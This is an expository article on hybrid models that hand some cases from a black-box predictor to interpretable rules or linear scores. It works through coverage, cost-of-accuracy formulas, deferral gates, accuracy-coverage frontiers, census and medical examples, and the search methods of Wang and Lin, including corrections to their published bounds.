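# Replacing part of a black-box model with an interpretable one, and what interpretability costs

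## What does it mean to replace part of a black-box model?

Machine-learning models turn a description of a case, such as a patient's test results or a defendant's record, into a prediction. Many of the most accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but the computation between them is too complex to follow. Replacing part of a black-box model means giving some of its work to a second model that people can understand, while the black box still does the rest. The second model produces part of the output itself, unlike the more familiar methods that try to explain a black box from the outside.

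*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) argues that a complex model with the best overall accuracy is not necessarily the best everywhere in the data. On some cases a short rule may do just as well, so it can replace the complex model there without losing accuracy. Elsewhere the rule is less accurate, and using it means giving up some accuracy for interpretability.

### Black boxes and readable models

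A random forest is a typical black box. The training program builds hundreds of decision trees, each on its own random sample of the data, and the forest predicts whatever most of the trees predict. A person can easily trace a case through one tree, but can't trace it through hundreds and explain why the vote went as it did. Neural networks are even harder to explain, because few of the individual calculations in their layers mean anything to a reader.

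Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts as a black box any model whose owner keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score based on more than 130 factors that US courts use widely in bail and parole decisions. Judging from its documentation, she thinks COMPAS would be readable if the company published it. Partial substitutes address complexity, which can remain even after a model is published, as it does with a random forest.

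An interpretable model is small and simple enough for a person to follow the whole computation. Rudin compares COMPAS with one such model, a rule list, which is a series of if-then rules read in order until one matches (a rule set is the unordered version). The entire model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned the list from data from Broward County, Florida, where the list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

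How small a model must be for people to follow it depends on the field and the reader. For structured data, Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Researchers usually measure size by counting the rules in a model, the conditions inside the rules, or the non-zero weights in a linear formula. Hardly anyone could follow a list of two hundred rules, even though it has the same form as a list of three.

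### Explaining, replacing, and replacing in part

Someone with an accurate model that nobody can understand has roughly three options: to explain its predictions afterwards, to replace it with an interpretable model, or to replace only the part that an interpretable model can handle.

Post hoc, or after-the-fact, explanation is a common choice. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the standard tools. LIME fits a linear model to the black box's outputs around a single case and takes each feature's importance from that model. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, using a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model predicts an income of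 $140,000 for someone when the average is $60,000. SHAP splits the $80,000 difference into $40,000 for a doctorate, $20,000 for a computer science major and $20,000 for being in California. SHAP works out these amounts after the prediction is made, so they are not numbers the black box added to reach $140,000.

Fidelity is the usual measure of how well such an account matches its model. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines it as how accurately an interpretable model imitates the black box, treating the black box's outputs as the correct answers. Rudin argues that fidelity cannot be perfect, because an explanation that matched the original completely would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. This argument applies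 most strongly to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower statement about one case could be true without making the model redundant, though the user would still have trouble checking it.

An explainer can also mislead when its predictions closely match the model's. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her datasets. An explainer could match the model's predictions quite accurately with the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black, even though the model doesn't use race.

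Replacing the whole model with an interpretable one leaves no black box to explain. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions, and reports that she has yet to find such a decision that required a black box. Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, consider a different situation that they think is more common, in which users accept only very simple models, but those models lose more accuracy than anyone will tolerate.

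Full and partial replacement can differ by a single line. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives another three-rule list for predicting reoffending. It predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five, and no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with one to three. The last line sends everyone the rules don't cover to a random forest, instead of predicting no arrest for them as Rudin's list does.

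For a 35-year-old defendant with no prior crimes, the first rule makes the prediction and the random forest plays no part, so the rule is a complete account of how the system reached its answer. This is why *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) can put a substitute's fidelity at 100% on the cases it handles. That figure does not mean that the rule agrees with the forest, which might well have predicted something different for this man, or that the rule's prediction is accurate.

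For the defendants who reach the forest, the prediction is as opaque as before. A reader learns only that no rule matched. Wang and Lin suggest running a post hoc explainer on those cases, so the two approaches can be combined.

### Replacing the black box on some cases

A system that divides its cases in this way is a hybrid model. Its general form is short. Let $h_s$ be the simple model, $h_c$ the complex one, and $\Omega$ the region of possible inputs that belongs to the simple model. Then

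$$f(x) = \begin{cases} h_s(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega, \\ h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The gate is the part of the system that checks whether a case lies in $\Omega$. When the simple model consists of rules, the rules also serve as the gate. A case that matches a rule gets its prediction from the rules, and a case that matches none goes to the black box. The reader can therefore see why a case went to the black box, even if they can't see how the black box makes its prediction.

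Wang illustrates the idea with a model that her algorithm learned from a public dataset on heart disease. It has three rules.

- If the patient is under 35 and has a maximum heart rate of 178 or more, predict heart disease.
- If serum cholesterol is 234 or more, the "thal" value is not 3, and the number of vessels is at least 1, predict heart disease.
- Otherwise, if the chest pain type is not 4 and the patient is over 40, predict no heart disease.

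A patient who matches none of these rules goes to the black box. Someone aged 50 with a cholesterol of 200 and type 2 chest pain misses the first two rules but matches the third, which predicts no heart disease. If the same patient had a cholesterol of 250, one vessel and a thal value other than 3, the prediction would be heart disease, because the rules for disease are checked first. A patient aged 38 with a heart rate of 160 and a cholesterol of 210 matches no rule and gets the black box's prediction.

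The example also shows that readability has limits. Wang's table doesn't explain the thal and chest pain codes, so even a cardiologist would need the dataset's codebook to understand two of the rules. A cardiologist might also dispute the first rule, since many healthy people under 35 can raise their heart rate above 178. A rule can be exactly faithful and still be bad, but a reader who can see the rule has a chance to notice.

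Wang compares the arrangement to a hospital. A resident or a nurse can diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms by standard matching, nearly as well as an experienced doctor could. The hospital calls in a senior doctor or several experts only if the symptoms fit no documented description, because it would be wasteful to convene them for everyone. The comparison fits the economics because rules use few features, so a hybrid can spare some patients an expensive test that the black box would have required. It fits the patient's position less well, because a patient can ask a senior doctor for reasons but cannot ask a black box.

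The natural measure of how much a hybrid has replaced is its coverage, the share of cases that the interpretable part decides. In a dataset of $n$ cases, coverage is the number that fall in $\Omega$ divided by $n$. If the three rules decide 60 patients out of 100, coverage is 0.6. Most papers on hybrid models call coverage "transparency". It ranges from 0 for a black box alone to 1 for an interpretable model alone. Coverage doesn't measure how readable each decision is, so the methods also limit the size of the rules.

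### Replacing a share of each prediction

The simple model need not take whole cases. It can instead contribute to every prediction and leave a remainder, the residual, to the black box. The Partially Interpretable Estimators of Wang and colleagues work this way. Their prediction (for a numerical outcome) has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_j \pi_j(x_j) + \kappa(x),$$

where each $\pi_j$ depends on one feature alone and $\kappa$, which gradient-boosted trees supply, takes care of interactions among features. In their example the system predicts an income of $150,000. A doctorate contributes $40,000, a computer science major $80,000 and a job in California $20,000. The last $10,000 comes from the black box, for combinations of features that the model cannot split into separate contributions.

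This looks like the SHAP breakdown, but here the system did add these numbers to get its answer, so the dollar figures for the doctorate and the major are exact. The drawback is that part of every prediction generally remains unexplained, and in a borderline case that part may decide the outcome. A hybrid model, by contrast, explains some people's predictions completely and others' not at all.

Both parts of such a model contribute to every prediction, so coverage can't measure how much of it is interpretable. Wang and colleagues instead divide the $R^2$ of the interpretable, additive part by the $R^2$ of the whole model, where $R^2$ is the proportion of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. If the additive part had an $R^2$ of 0.72 alone and the whole model had an $R^2$ of 0.80, the score would be 0.9.

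### Replacing a component inside a network

In a neural network there is another place to cut. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a sublayer that transforms the internal representation of each word or word fragment separately. Researchers can train a more readable component to do the job of one such sublayer. The transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes, takes the same input as the MLP and approximates its output as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Its training minimises

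$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises any difference from the original sublayer's output. The second penalises the total activation of the features, $z(x)$, so that only a few are active at a time. The hope is that a person can then attach a meaning to each. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaces the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder that uses 32 features at a time.

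Whether a transcoder is a substitute or an explanation depends on how researchers use it. Many read its features and draw conclusions about the original network, a practice that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as reading the replacement as a proxy for the model. Used this way, a transcoder is a post hoc explanation with imperfect fidelity. If researchers splice it into the network, so that the later layers run on its output, it becomes a partial substitute. Its approximation error then alters the network's predictions, and researchers can measure the effect as lost accuracy.

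A close copy of a sublayer also does not guarantee that the network will behave as before. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output better than a pruned set of the MLP's own neurons does, but that the pruned set is the more faithful replacement.

### Where the idea came from

Models that split data among different methods predate concern about black boxes. In 1996 Kohavi proposed NBTree in *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers*. Wang names it as a forerunner, as do Wang and Lin. A decision tree sorts the cases into segments, and a naive Bayes classifier at the end of each branch makes the prediction by adding up the evidence from each attribute as though the attributes were independent. That assumption is often false for a whole dataset, so Kohavi's algorithm searches for segments where it is closer to true. NBTree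 outperformed both decision trees and naive Bayes used alone on the three largest datasets he tested. It contained no black box, since people can read both decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, and Kohavi wanted accuracy on large databases at least as much as readability.

In 2019, Wang gave the two models different roles. One is an existing black box, and the other takes over some of its cases. The training objective rewards coverage as well as accuracy and small size. Her method needs only the black box's predictions, so the black box can be of any type. Wang and Lin generalised the scheme in 2021, with linear models as an alternative to rules, and plotted accuracy against coverage for the whole range from pure black box to pure interpretable model. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, take that plot as an answer to a long dispute over whether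 accuracy and interpretability conflict. They point out that the trade-off can be measured for a given dataset and pair of models.

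## When is interpretability free, and how is its cost calculated?

Wang describes the black box as "overkill" on cases where a simple rule would do as well, and calls the coverage gained there free. One can check such a claim by comparing the number of errors the simple model makes on the cases it takes over with the number the black box would have made on those same cases.

### The cost identity

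Let $C$ be coverage, $e_s$ the simple model's error rate on the covered cases, and $e_c$ the black box's error rate on the same cases. Let $u$ be the black box's error rate on the cases that stay with it. The overall error rates are

$$\text{black box alone: } C e_c + (1-C)\,u, \qquad \text{hybrid: } C e_s + (1-C)\,u.$$

The black box decides the uncovered cases in both systems, so the terms containing $u$ cancel when we subtract:

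$$\text{accuracy lost} = C\,(e_s - e_c).$$

Suppose rules replace the black box for 600 of a hospital's 1,000 patients and misdiagnose 60 of those 600, where the black box would have misdiagnosed 48. The hybrid makes 12 more errors per 1,000 patients, so accuracy falls by 1.2 percentage points. This loss equals the share of patients the rules handle (0.6) times the difference between the two error rates on those patients (10% and 8%).

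Because $u$ cancels, the cost doesn't depend on how well either model would do on the cases the black box keeps. Rules that would do very badly on the other 400 patients cost no more than rules that would do fairly well on them, so comparing the two models on all 1,000 patients could badly overstate the cost of a partial replacement.

The identity assumes that the black box stays the same. Some training methods refit the black box to the cases it still handles, which changes $u$ and adds a second term to the loss.

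### Free on average

Replacement is free when $e_s$ is no larger than $e_c$. If $e_s$ is smaller, the hybrid is more accurate than the black box alone. But both are averages over all the covered cases, so they can be equal even when replacement greatly changes the errors on individual cases.

For a yes-or-no prediction this is easy to see. A covered case on which the two models agree adds nothing to the cost, whether they are both right or both wrong. Let $b$ be the number of covered cases that only the black box gets right and $r$ the number that only the rules get right. With $n$ cases in all,

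$$\text{accuracy lost} = \frac{b - r}{n}.$$

The hospital's 12 extra errors could come from $b = 12$ and $r = 0$, or from $b = 60$ and $r = 48$. If $b$ and $r$ were both 40, the replacement would be free, since the total number of errors would not change. But it would misdiagnose 40 patients whom the black box would have diagnosed correctly, and correctly diagnose 40 others whom the black box would have misdiagnosed. The 40 newly misdiagnosed patients could be mostly old, or mostly from one ward.

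Free coverage harms nobody when the interpretable model and the black box agree on every covered case. Ferry and colleagues illustrate several hybrid models that make identical predictions but use the interpretable model in different regions. Choosing among these hybrids changes who gets a readable decision without changing any decision.

### The ideal gate

Most owners of a black box would presumably give up some accuracy to increase coverage $C$, so the gate needs an exchange rate $\theta$ between the two. An owner with $\theta = 0.02$ will accept two extra errors for every hundred cases that move to the simple model, and wants the gate that maximises accuracy plus $\theta C$.

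Wang and Lin build this exchange rate into their training objective, which they minimise:

$$\text{error} + \alpha_1 \times (\text{number of conditions in the rules}) - \alpha_2 \times \text{coverage}.$$

Their $\alpha_2$ is $\theta$, and $\alpha_1$ is a separate charge for the length of the rules. Leave that charge aside for now and take both models as given. For a case with features $x$, let $\varepsilon_s(x)$ and $\varepsilon_c(x)$ be the probabilities that the simple model and the black box get it wrong. Moving the case to the simple model earns $\theta$ and costs $\varepsilon_s(x) - \varepsilon_c(x)$ in expected errors. The total is a sum of such terms, one per case, and no case affects another's term. The best gate therefore treats each case separately:

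$$\text{send } x \text{ to the simple model if } \; \varepsilon_s(x) - \varepsilon_c(x) \le \theta.$$

At $\theta = 0$, this gate covers only cases on which the simple model is at least as likely to be right as the black box. This is stricter than free coverage because gains on some cases cannot offset expected losses on others. At a positive $\theta$, the expected loss on each covered case is at most $\theta$, so the overall expected loss is at most $\theta C$.

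### Rejecting and deferring

The rule is older than hybrid models. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied classifiers that may decline to answer. If declining always carries a penalty $c$, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least $1-c$. This is the ideal gate with a constant $c$ in place of $\varepsilon_c(x) + \theta$. El-Yaniv and Wiener's selective classification (2010) limits how often the classifier may decline instead of penalizing it for declining. No one takes over the declined cases in either setting.

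In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, a classifier can pass a case to an expert, usually a human, who is better at some cases than at others. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's most probable label. If the expert is a black box, this rule is the ideal gate at $\theta = 0$, except in how it settles ties. Their framework also allows a penalty for consulting the expert, and a penalty of $\theta$ gives the ideal gate for other values of $\theta$. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring as $\alpha$ times the expert's error plus a constant $\beta$, which can represent the expense of running the expert. In a hybrid model, $\beta$ is the penalty the owner assigns to a decision that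 can't be interpreted.

Mozannar and Sontag also show how fitting the simple model first and adding the gate later can go wrong. In their example, there are two groups of people, and an expert is always right about the larger one. A straight line can separate the two labels in the smaller group but not in the larger, and both the classifier and the gate have to be straight lines. A classifier trained on everyone will probably fit neither group well. If the two are trained together, the gate can separate the groups and send the larger one to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one. So $e_s$ depends on whether the simple model was trained for the cases it will actually cover.

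The two fields have different requirements for the gate, however. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, note that learning to defer aims to reduce mistakes in uncertain situations, and that interpretability plays no role in it. Their models require a gate people can read.

### Why a readable gate costs extra

The ideal gate compares the interpretable model's probability of error with the black box's. Its boundary therefore depends on where the black box does well or badly, and can be as complicated as the black box itself. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. One standard approach in learning to defer is to train another model to predict when the expert will be right, then compare its confidence with the classifier's. In a hybrid model, this adds a second black box to control the gate.

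An opaque gate would undermine the explanations even for covered cases. Schwartz and colleagues ask that an explanation be sufficient, meaning that it determines the prediction, so any two cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. With an opaque gate, two patients could match the same rule and one of them could still go to the black box, so the rule would no longer explain either patient's prediction.

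A readable gate has to work with coarser regions. In a decision tree the natural region is a leaf, the group of cases that end up at the same point after answering the tree's questions. When the aim is to minimise errors plus a charge $\lambda$ for each deferred case, Schwartz and colleagues defer a leaf if

$$\text{black box's errors in the leaf} + \lambda \times \text{cases in the leaf} < \text{errors of the leaf's majority label}.$$

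Penalizing each deferred case by $\lambda$ has the same effect as rewarding each covered case by $\theta$, so this is the ideal gate applied to whole leaves. Suppose a leaf has 200 cases, of which the majority label gets 30 wrong and the black box gets 20 wrong. At $\lambda = 0.04$, the black box's errors plus the penalty for deferring come to $20 + 200 \times 0.04 = 28$. This is less than the tree's 30 errors, so the leaf goes to the black box. At $\lambda = 0.06$, the total is 32, so the tree keeps the leaf.

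Keeping or deferring a whole leaf means making some choices that the ideal gate would not. Write $d(x)$ for $\varepsilon_s(x) - \varepsilon_c(x)$. Compared with the ideal gate for the same two models, a readable gate loses

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d(x)-\theta)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{covered},\, d(x)>\theta\}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\theta-d(x))\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{not covered},\, d(x)\le\theta\}\big].$$

The first term comes from cases covered by the rules that should go to the black box, and the second from cases sent to the black box that the rules could cover. Suppose a rule covers 100 patients. Its error rate matches the black box's for 80 of them and is ten percentage points higher for the other 20. Its average excess error is two points, which is below $\theta = 0.03$, so the rule is worth having. The ideal gate would still do better by sending the 20 to the black box. This would avoid two expected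 errors and give up coverage worth 0.6 of an error, a net gain of 1.4 errors.

Schwartz and colleagues construct a dataset of seven cases, for a different purpose, in which the effect is much larger. Each case has two yes-or-no features, and the correct label is "yes" when the features match. The black box is always right. The simple model is a tree with one split, and each of its two branches must either predict the same label for all its cases or defer them all. If the tree splits on the first feature, one branch has three cases and gets one wrong, and the other has four and gets two wrong. The tree can cover all seven cases with three errors, four with two errors, three with one error, or none with no errors, so it has no free coverage. But if the four-case branch predicts "yes", all three errors fall on cases where the second feature is "no". A gate that could also use the second feature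 would cover the other four cases without error.

That gate happens to be easy to read. On real data, such a simple rule rarely captures the exceptions, and each further question makes the model longer.

The extra cost shrinks if the black box is about equally reliable on all inputs. Then $\varepsilon_c(x)$ is roughly constant and the ideal gate becomes Chow's rule, which depends only on the simple model's confidence. Wang and Lin's linear hybrid has a gate of this form. It computes a weighted score for each case, classifies the cases with high or low scores itself, and sends those in between to the black box.

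### The accuracy-coverage frontier

Varying $\theta$ produces a series of hybrid models. The accuracy-coverage frontier plots the best accuracy available at each level of coverage. Wang and Lin called it an "efficient frontier" in 2019 and a "Pareto frontier" in 2021. No model in the series beats one on the frontier on both accuracy and coverage.

Its slope is the cost of giving the next case to the simple model. With an ideal gate and a fixed simple model, cases move from the black box to the simple model in order of $d(x)$, starting with those where the simple model has the biggest advantage. Here is an invented example with 100 cases in four equal groups.

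| Group added | Extra errors per 100 cases in the group | Coverage | Accuracy compared with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | 0.25 | +1 point |
| Second | 0 | 0.50 | +1 point |
| Third | 4 | 0.75 | no change |
| Fourth | 20 | 1.00 | −5 points |

The fully interpretable model is five points worse than the black box, but three quarters of the cases can move to it for free, meaning with no loss of overall accuracy. The third group is free only because the first group's gains offset its losses. An owner with $\theta = 0.02$ would stop at a coverage of 0.5, because the third group adds four errors per hundred cases and the owner will accept only two. The best coverage for a given owner is therefore different from the free coverage, which is 0.75 here.

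Each group here reduces accuracy more than the last, so the curve bends steadily downwards, and setting $\theta$ equal to its downward slope can select any point where it bends. Readable gates don't guarantee this shape. In the seven-case dataset, covering four cases with two errors is the best choice if at least four must be covered, but no value of $\theta$ selects it. For this choice to score better than covering all seven, $\theta$ must be below 1/3, since covering three more cases would add only one error, but for it to score better than covering only three, $\theta$ must be above 1.

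Someone who searched only by varying $\theta$ would therefore cover all seven and make one more error than necessary, a difference of 14 percentage points in a dataset this small. Schwartz and colleagues show that the gap approaches 25 points in larger versions of the example, but report that it is much smaller or absent in many randomly generated datasets. In their experiments, setting a fixed limit on deferral and penalizing it gave results within 0.3 points of each other, on a score that averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. Varying the penalty seems good enough in practice, though a hard coverage requirement is worth checking directly.

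### A worked example: predicting income

Wang and Lin's 2019 preprint has enough figures to try all this on a real model. The data describe 48,842 people from a census, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The black box is AdaBoost, which combines the votes of many small models (800 here), and it scores 85.6% on the fifth of the data that Wang and Lin kept for testing. Their hybrid puts two rules in front of it. Both predict an income below $50,000:

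- The person has no capital gains or losses, has at most 13 years of education and no bachelor's degree, and doesn't work in technical support.
- The person is 41 or younger, has no capital gains, works under 40 hours a week and isn't married to a civilian spouse.

The rules cover 71.6% of people, AdaBoost decides the rest, and the hybrid scores 85.0%. The 2021 journal version gives the same figures. (In both versions the caption above these rules names a juvenile delinquency dataset, but the rules and the surrounding text are plainly about the census.)

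The loss is 0.6 points overall. Dividing by coverage gives the loss on the covered cases:

$$e_s - e_c = \frac{0.6}{0.716} \approx 0.84 \text{ points}.$$

For an owner who ignores the length of the rules, the hybrid beats AdaBoost alone if $\theta$ is above roughly 0.0084, or about 0.84 extra errors per hundred people covered. Because the published accuracies are rounded, the true threshold could be between about 0.7 and 1.0 errors per hundred. The calculation doesn't require either model's accuracy on the covered cases.

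In the test set of about 9,770 people, the rules cover about 7,000, and the hybrid makes a net total of about 59 more errors than AdaBoost alone. Both rules predict low incomes, so they can disagree with AdaBoost only about people it would place above $50,000. Every new mistake is therefore a high earner whom the rules put in the lower group, and every correction is a low earner whom AdaBoost had placed above $50,000. If a lender used the system, the new mistakes would fall on people who could afford the loan.

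Wang and Lin also fitted a linear substitute to the same black box. It covers 39.0% of people, and the hybrid is 86.1% accurate, half a point better than AdaBoost alone. The substitute is therefore about 1.3 points more accurate than AdaBoost on the people it covers. Part of this gain may be luck, because half a point is about 49 people, and Wang and Lin plotted the test accuracy of many hybrids trained with different settings, some of which will look better than they are by chance.

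In the same results, C4.5, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, matches the two-rule hybrid's accuracy of 85.0%. People can read the whole tree, so its coverage is 1, compared with 0.716 for the hybrid, and it is the better choice at any positive $\theta$. The hybrid can be the better choice only if the owner also penalizes length, as Wang and Lin do with $\alpha_1$. It has two rules with nine conditions in total, while Wang and Lin allowed the trees up to 29 leaves.

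A short model helps an auditor who has to check all of it. Brevity matters less to the person whose income the model predicts, who needs to follow only one path through the tree. A tree with 29 leaves can keep every path to at most five questions, and the hybrid's first rule already has five conditions. For more than a quarter of people, none of the hybrid's rules apply, and an ensemble of 800 models makes the prediction.

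The calculated cost also depends on which black box is used for comparison. XGBoost, another tree ensemble that Wang and Lin trained, scores 86.2% on the census data, so the hybrid and the C4.5 tree are both 1.2 points behind the best model available. Dividing that gap by the hybrid's coverage would be a mistake because AdaBoost, not XGBoost, classifies the uncovered cases.

Wang and Lin acknowledge in the journal version that a hybrid must compete with fully interpretable models as well as with its own black box. They recommend drawing one frontier through every model that a user would accept as readable. On a cardiovascular disease dataset, this eliminated two of their hybrids, which covered less than half the patients and still ranked patients by risk less accurately than a linear formula with 19 non-zero weights. Users who find multiplying and adding 19 terms too laborious would reject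 the formula, so the two hybrids would remain options for them.

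## How is a simple model fitted around an existing black box?

Wang (2019) published a method for putting readable rules in front of an existing, accurate black box. Wang and Lin added a version that uses a linear score. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) describes a version that produces several hybrids at once. All three methods need only the training cases, their correct labels and the black box's prediction for each case, so a company could let someone else fit the simple model without revealing its black box.

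A method that compares simple rules with a black box on the black box's own training data will tend to give the rules too few cases, because a black box usually makes fewer errors on the cases it learned from than on new ones. Suppose the black box is wrong on 2% of its training cases and 15% of new ones, while a simple rule is wrong on 12% of both. The rule looks ten points worse on the training data, although it is three points better on new cases. Ferry and colleagues fitted the rules and the black box to the same 60% of each dataset, then chose among settings on a separate 20%, which should correct some of this bias.

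### Hybrid Rule Sets

Wang's Hybrid Rule Sets have the form of the heart disease model described earlier. Positive rules, which predict "yes", come first, then negative rules, which predict "no", and then the black box. Training looks for the rules that minimise

$$\Lambda = \text{error} + \theta_1 \times (\text{number of rules}) - \theta_2 \times \text{coverage},$$

where the error is that of the whole hybrid on the training data. The reward $\theta_2$ is the exchange rate $\theta$ between errors and coverage, and $\theta_1$ is a fee for each rule.

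Take 1,000 training cases, with $\theta_1 = 0.005$ and $\theta_2 = 0.02$. A candidate rule would take 400 cases from the black box and make two more errors on them. Adding it changes the objective by

$$0.002 + 0.005 - 0.008 = -0.001,$$

which is an improvement. Measured in errors, the rule's fee is five and its coverage earns eight, so it breaks even at three extra errors. A rule that took over only 200 cases would earn four, less than its fee. It would have to make at least two fewer errors than the black box to be worth adding.

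Fitting the simple model is difficult because there are so many possible models. Pan and colleagues turned the census data into 126 yes-or-no conditions. Those give about 8,000 possible rules of one or two conditions and more than ten million of up to four, and any collection of such rules is a possible model. Wang limits the search with FP-Growth, a standard algorithm that finds every combination of conditions that occurs together in at least a chosen number of cases. This gives one pool of candidate positive rules and one of candidate negative rules, and the search uses only these. Before this step, Wang turns each numerical feature into conditions by cutting it at four points, so rules can use only those points as thresholds.

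The search is a stochastic local search, which means that it makes small random changes to a model and keeps some of them. It starts with no rules, so the first model is the black box alone. At each step it tries one of three kinds of change, with roughly equal probability:

- remove a rule, which makes the model shorter;
- add a rule, which raises coverage;
- pick a training case that the hybrid gets wrong, and change a rule that might correct it.

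The correction depends on which part made the mistake. If a positive rule misclassified the case, the search removes a positive rule that matches the case. If a negative rule did, the search either removes it or adds a matching positive rule, because positive rules take precedence. The search can't change the black box, so if the black box misclassified the case, the search adds a matching rule with the right label. It chooses which rule to add or remove sometimes by precision (the share of a rule's cases that it gets right) and sometimes at random.

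The search always accepts a change that lowers $\Lambda$, and accepts one that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/\text{temperature}}$. Accepting some bad changes lets it leave a model that no single change can improve when better models exist further away. The temperature is supposed to fall during the run, so that bad changes are accepted less often, and the method returns the best model it found.

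The published formulas for the temperature differ. The text of both 2019 preprints gives the temperature at step $t$ out of $T$ as $C_0^{1-t/T}$. This falls only if $C_0$ is above 1, and even then it never drops below 1. Single changes often move $\Lambda$ by only a few thousandths, so the search would accept nearly all of them until the end. Wang's listing of the algorithm uses $C_0^{t/T}$, which makes more sense. With $C_0 = 0.001$, for example, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.001. A change that raises $\Lambda$ by 0.002 then has a 94% chance of acceptance halfway through and a 14% chance at the end.

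### Which models the search can rule out

Some models can't be the best, and a little algebra identifies them. Let $\Lambda_{\text{best}}$ be the lowest value the search has found so far. The best possible model has a value no higher than this. Its error is at least 0 and its coverage at most 1, so its value is also at least $\theta_1 \times (\text{number of rules}) - \theta_2$. Putting the two together gives a limit on size:

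$$\text{number of rules} \le \frac{\Lambda_{\text{best}} + \theta_2}{\theta_1}.$$

A similar argument limits coverage from below. If the best model has any rules, it pays at least one fee of $\theta_1$, and only coverage can earn that back. So

$$\text{covered cases} \ge \frac{N(\theta_1 - \Lambda_{\text{best}})}{\theta_2},$$

where $N$ is the number of training cases. The preprint of Wang's paper leaves out the factor $N$, both in the theorem and in the algorithm, and Wang and Lin include it. Without $N$ the formula never requires more than one covered case, so it would have almost no effect on the search.

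Suppose the search has found a model with three rules, 80% coverage and a 10% error rate, with $\theta_1 = 0.005$ and a large $\theta_2$ of 0.5. Its value is $0.10 + 0.015 - 0.40 = -0.285$, so the best model has at most 43 rules and covers at least 58% of cases. The search has to remove a rule whenever the current model exceeds the size limit, and add one whenever its coverage is too low. At $\theta_2 = 0.02$ the same model has a value of 0.099. The size limit falls to 23 rules, but the coverage limit is negative and excludes nothing. The coverage limit can exclude models only when $\Lambda_{\text{best}}$ drops below the penalty for one rule, which requires a high reward for coverage or a very accurate hybrid.

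Another bound shrinks the pool of candidate rules before the search begins. A rule that matches very few cases can't improve the objective enough to offset the penalty for adding it, so FP-Growth can leave it out. According to both preprints, the best model contains no positive rule that matches fewer than $N\theta_1$ cases and no negative rule that matches fewer than $N\theta_1/(1-\theta_2)$.

These figures are too high. The proof, which Wang and Lin print, takes a rule out of the best model and works out how much worse the remainder could be. Suppose the rule matches $s$ cases. Removing it saves $\theta_1$. In the worst case the rule was right about all $s$ cases and the black box is wrong about all of them, which adds $s/N$ to the error. Those cases also stop counting towards coverage, which costs another $\theta_2 s/N$. For positive rules the proof leaves this second cost out, by assuming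 that negative rules pick up every case. For negative rules it enters the cost with the wrong sign. With the cost included, removal is certain to help only if $s(1+\theta_2)/N < \theta_1$, so the bound that holds for both kinds of rule is

$$s \ge \frac{N\theta_1}{1+\theta_2}.$$

The published bound can discard a useful rule. For example, with 1,000 cases, $\theta_1 = 0.005$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, it excludes negative rules that match fewer than ten cases. Suppose the only candidate is a negative rule that matches six cases, and it is right about all six while the black box is wrong. Adding the rule changes the objective by $-0.006 + 0.005 - 0.003 = -0.004$, so the best model includes it. The corrected bound keeps any rule that matches at least four cases.

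In practice the error probably does little harm. At $\theta_2 = 0.02$ the published and corrected bounds differ by at most one case in this example, and a rule based on six cases in a thousand is likely to fail on new data. Pan and colleagues required rules to match at least 5% of cases, and Ferry and colleagues at least 1%. But the error does undermine the claim that pruning never removes the best model from the search.

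Even with correct bounds, a local search can stop before it finds the best model, and this seems to have happened in one of Wang's published examples. The data describe 51,228 online appeals for help with medical bills, and the task is to predict which will raise less than a tenth of their target. The black box is a neural network that uses a week of daily activity. Because the two parts of a hybrid can use different features, Wang was able to restrict the rules to facts known on the day of launch, so that patients could get an early warning.

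One of the four positive rules predicts failure for every appeal launched before the 18th of a month. Another predicts failure for appeals launched before the 6th that meet two further conditions. The first rule already covers all of these appeals, so deleting the second would remove its penalty without changing any prediction.

Two of the negative rules in the same model also require that the month is not June. This condition has no effect, because a positive rule already covers every appeal launched in June. Removing it would not improve an objective that penalizes the number of rules, but it would improve one that penalizes the number of conditions, as Wang and Lin's does.

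### Hybrid linear models

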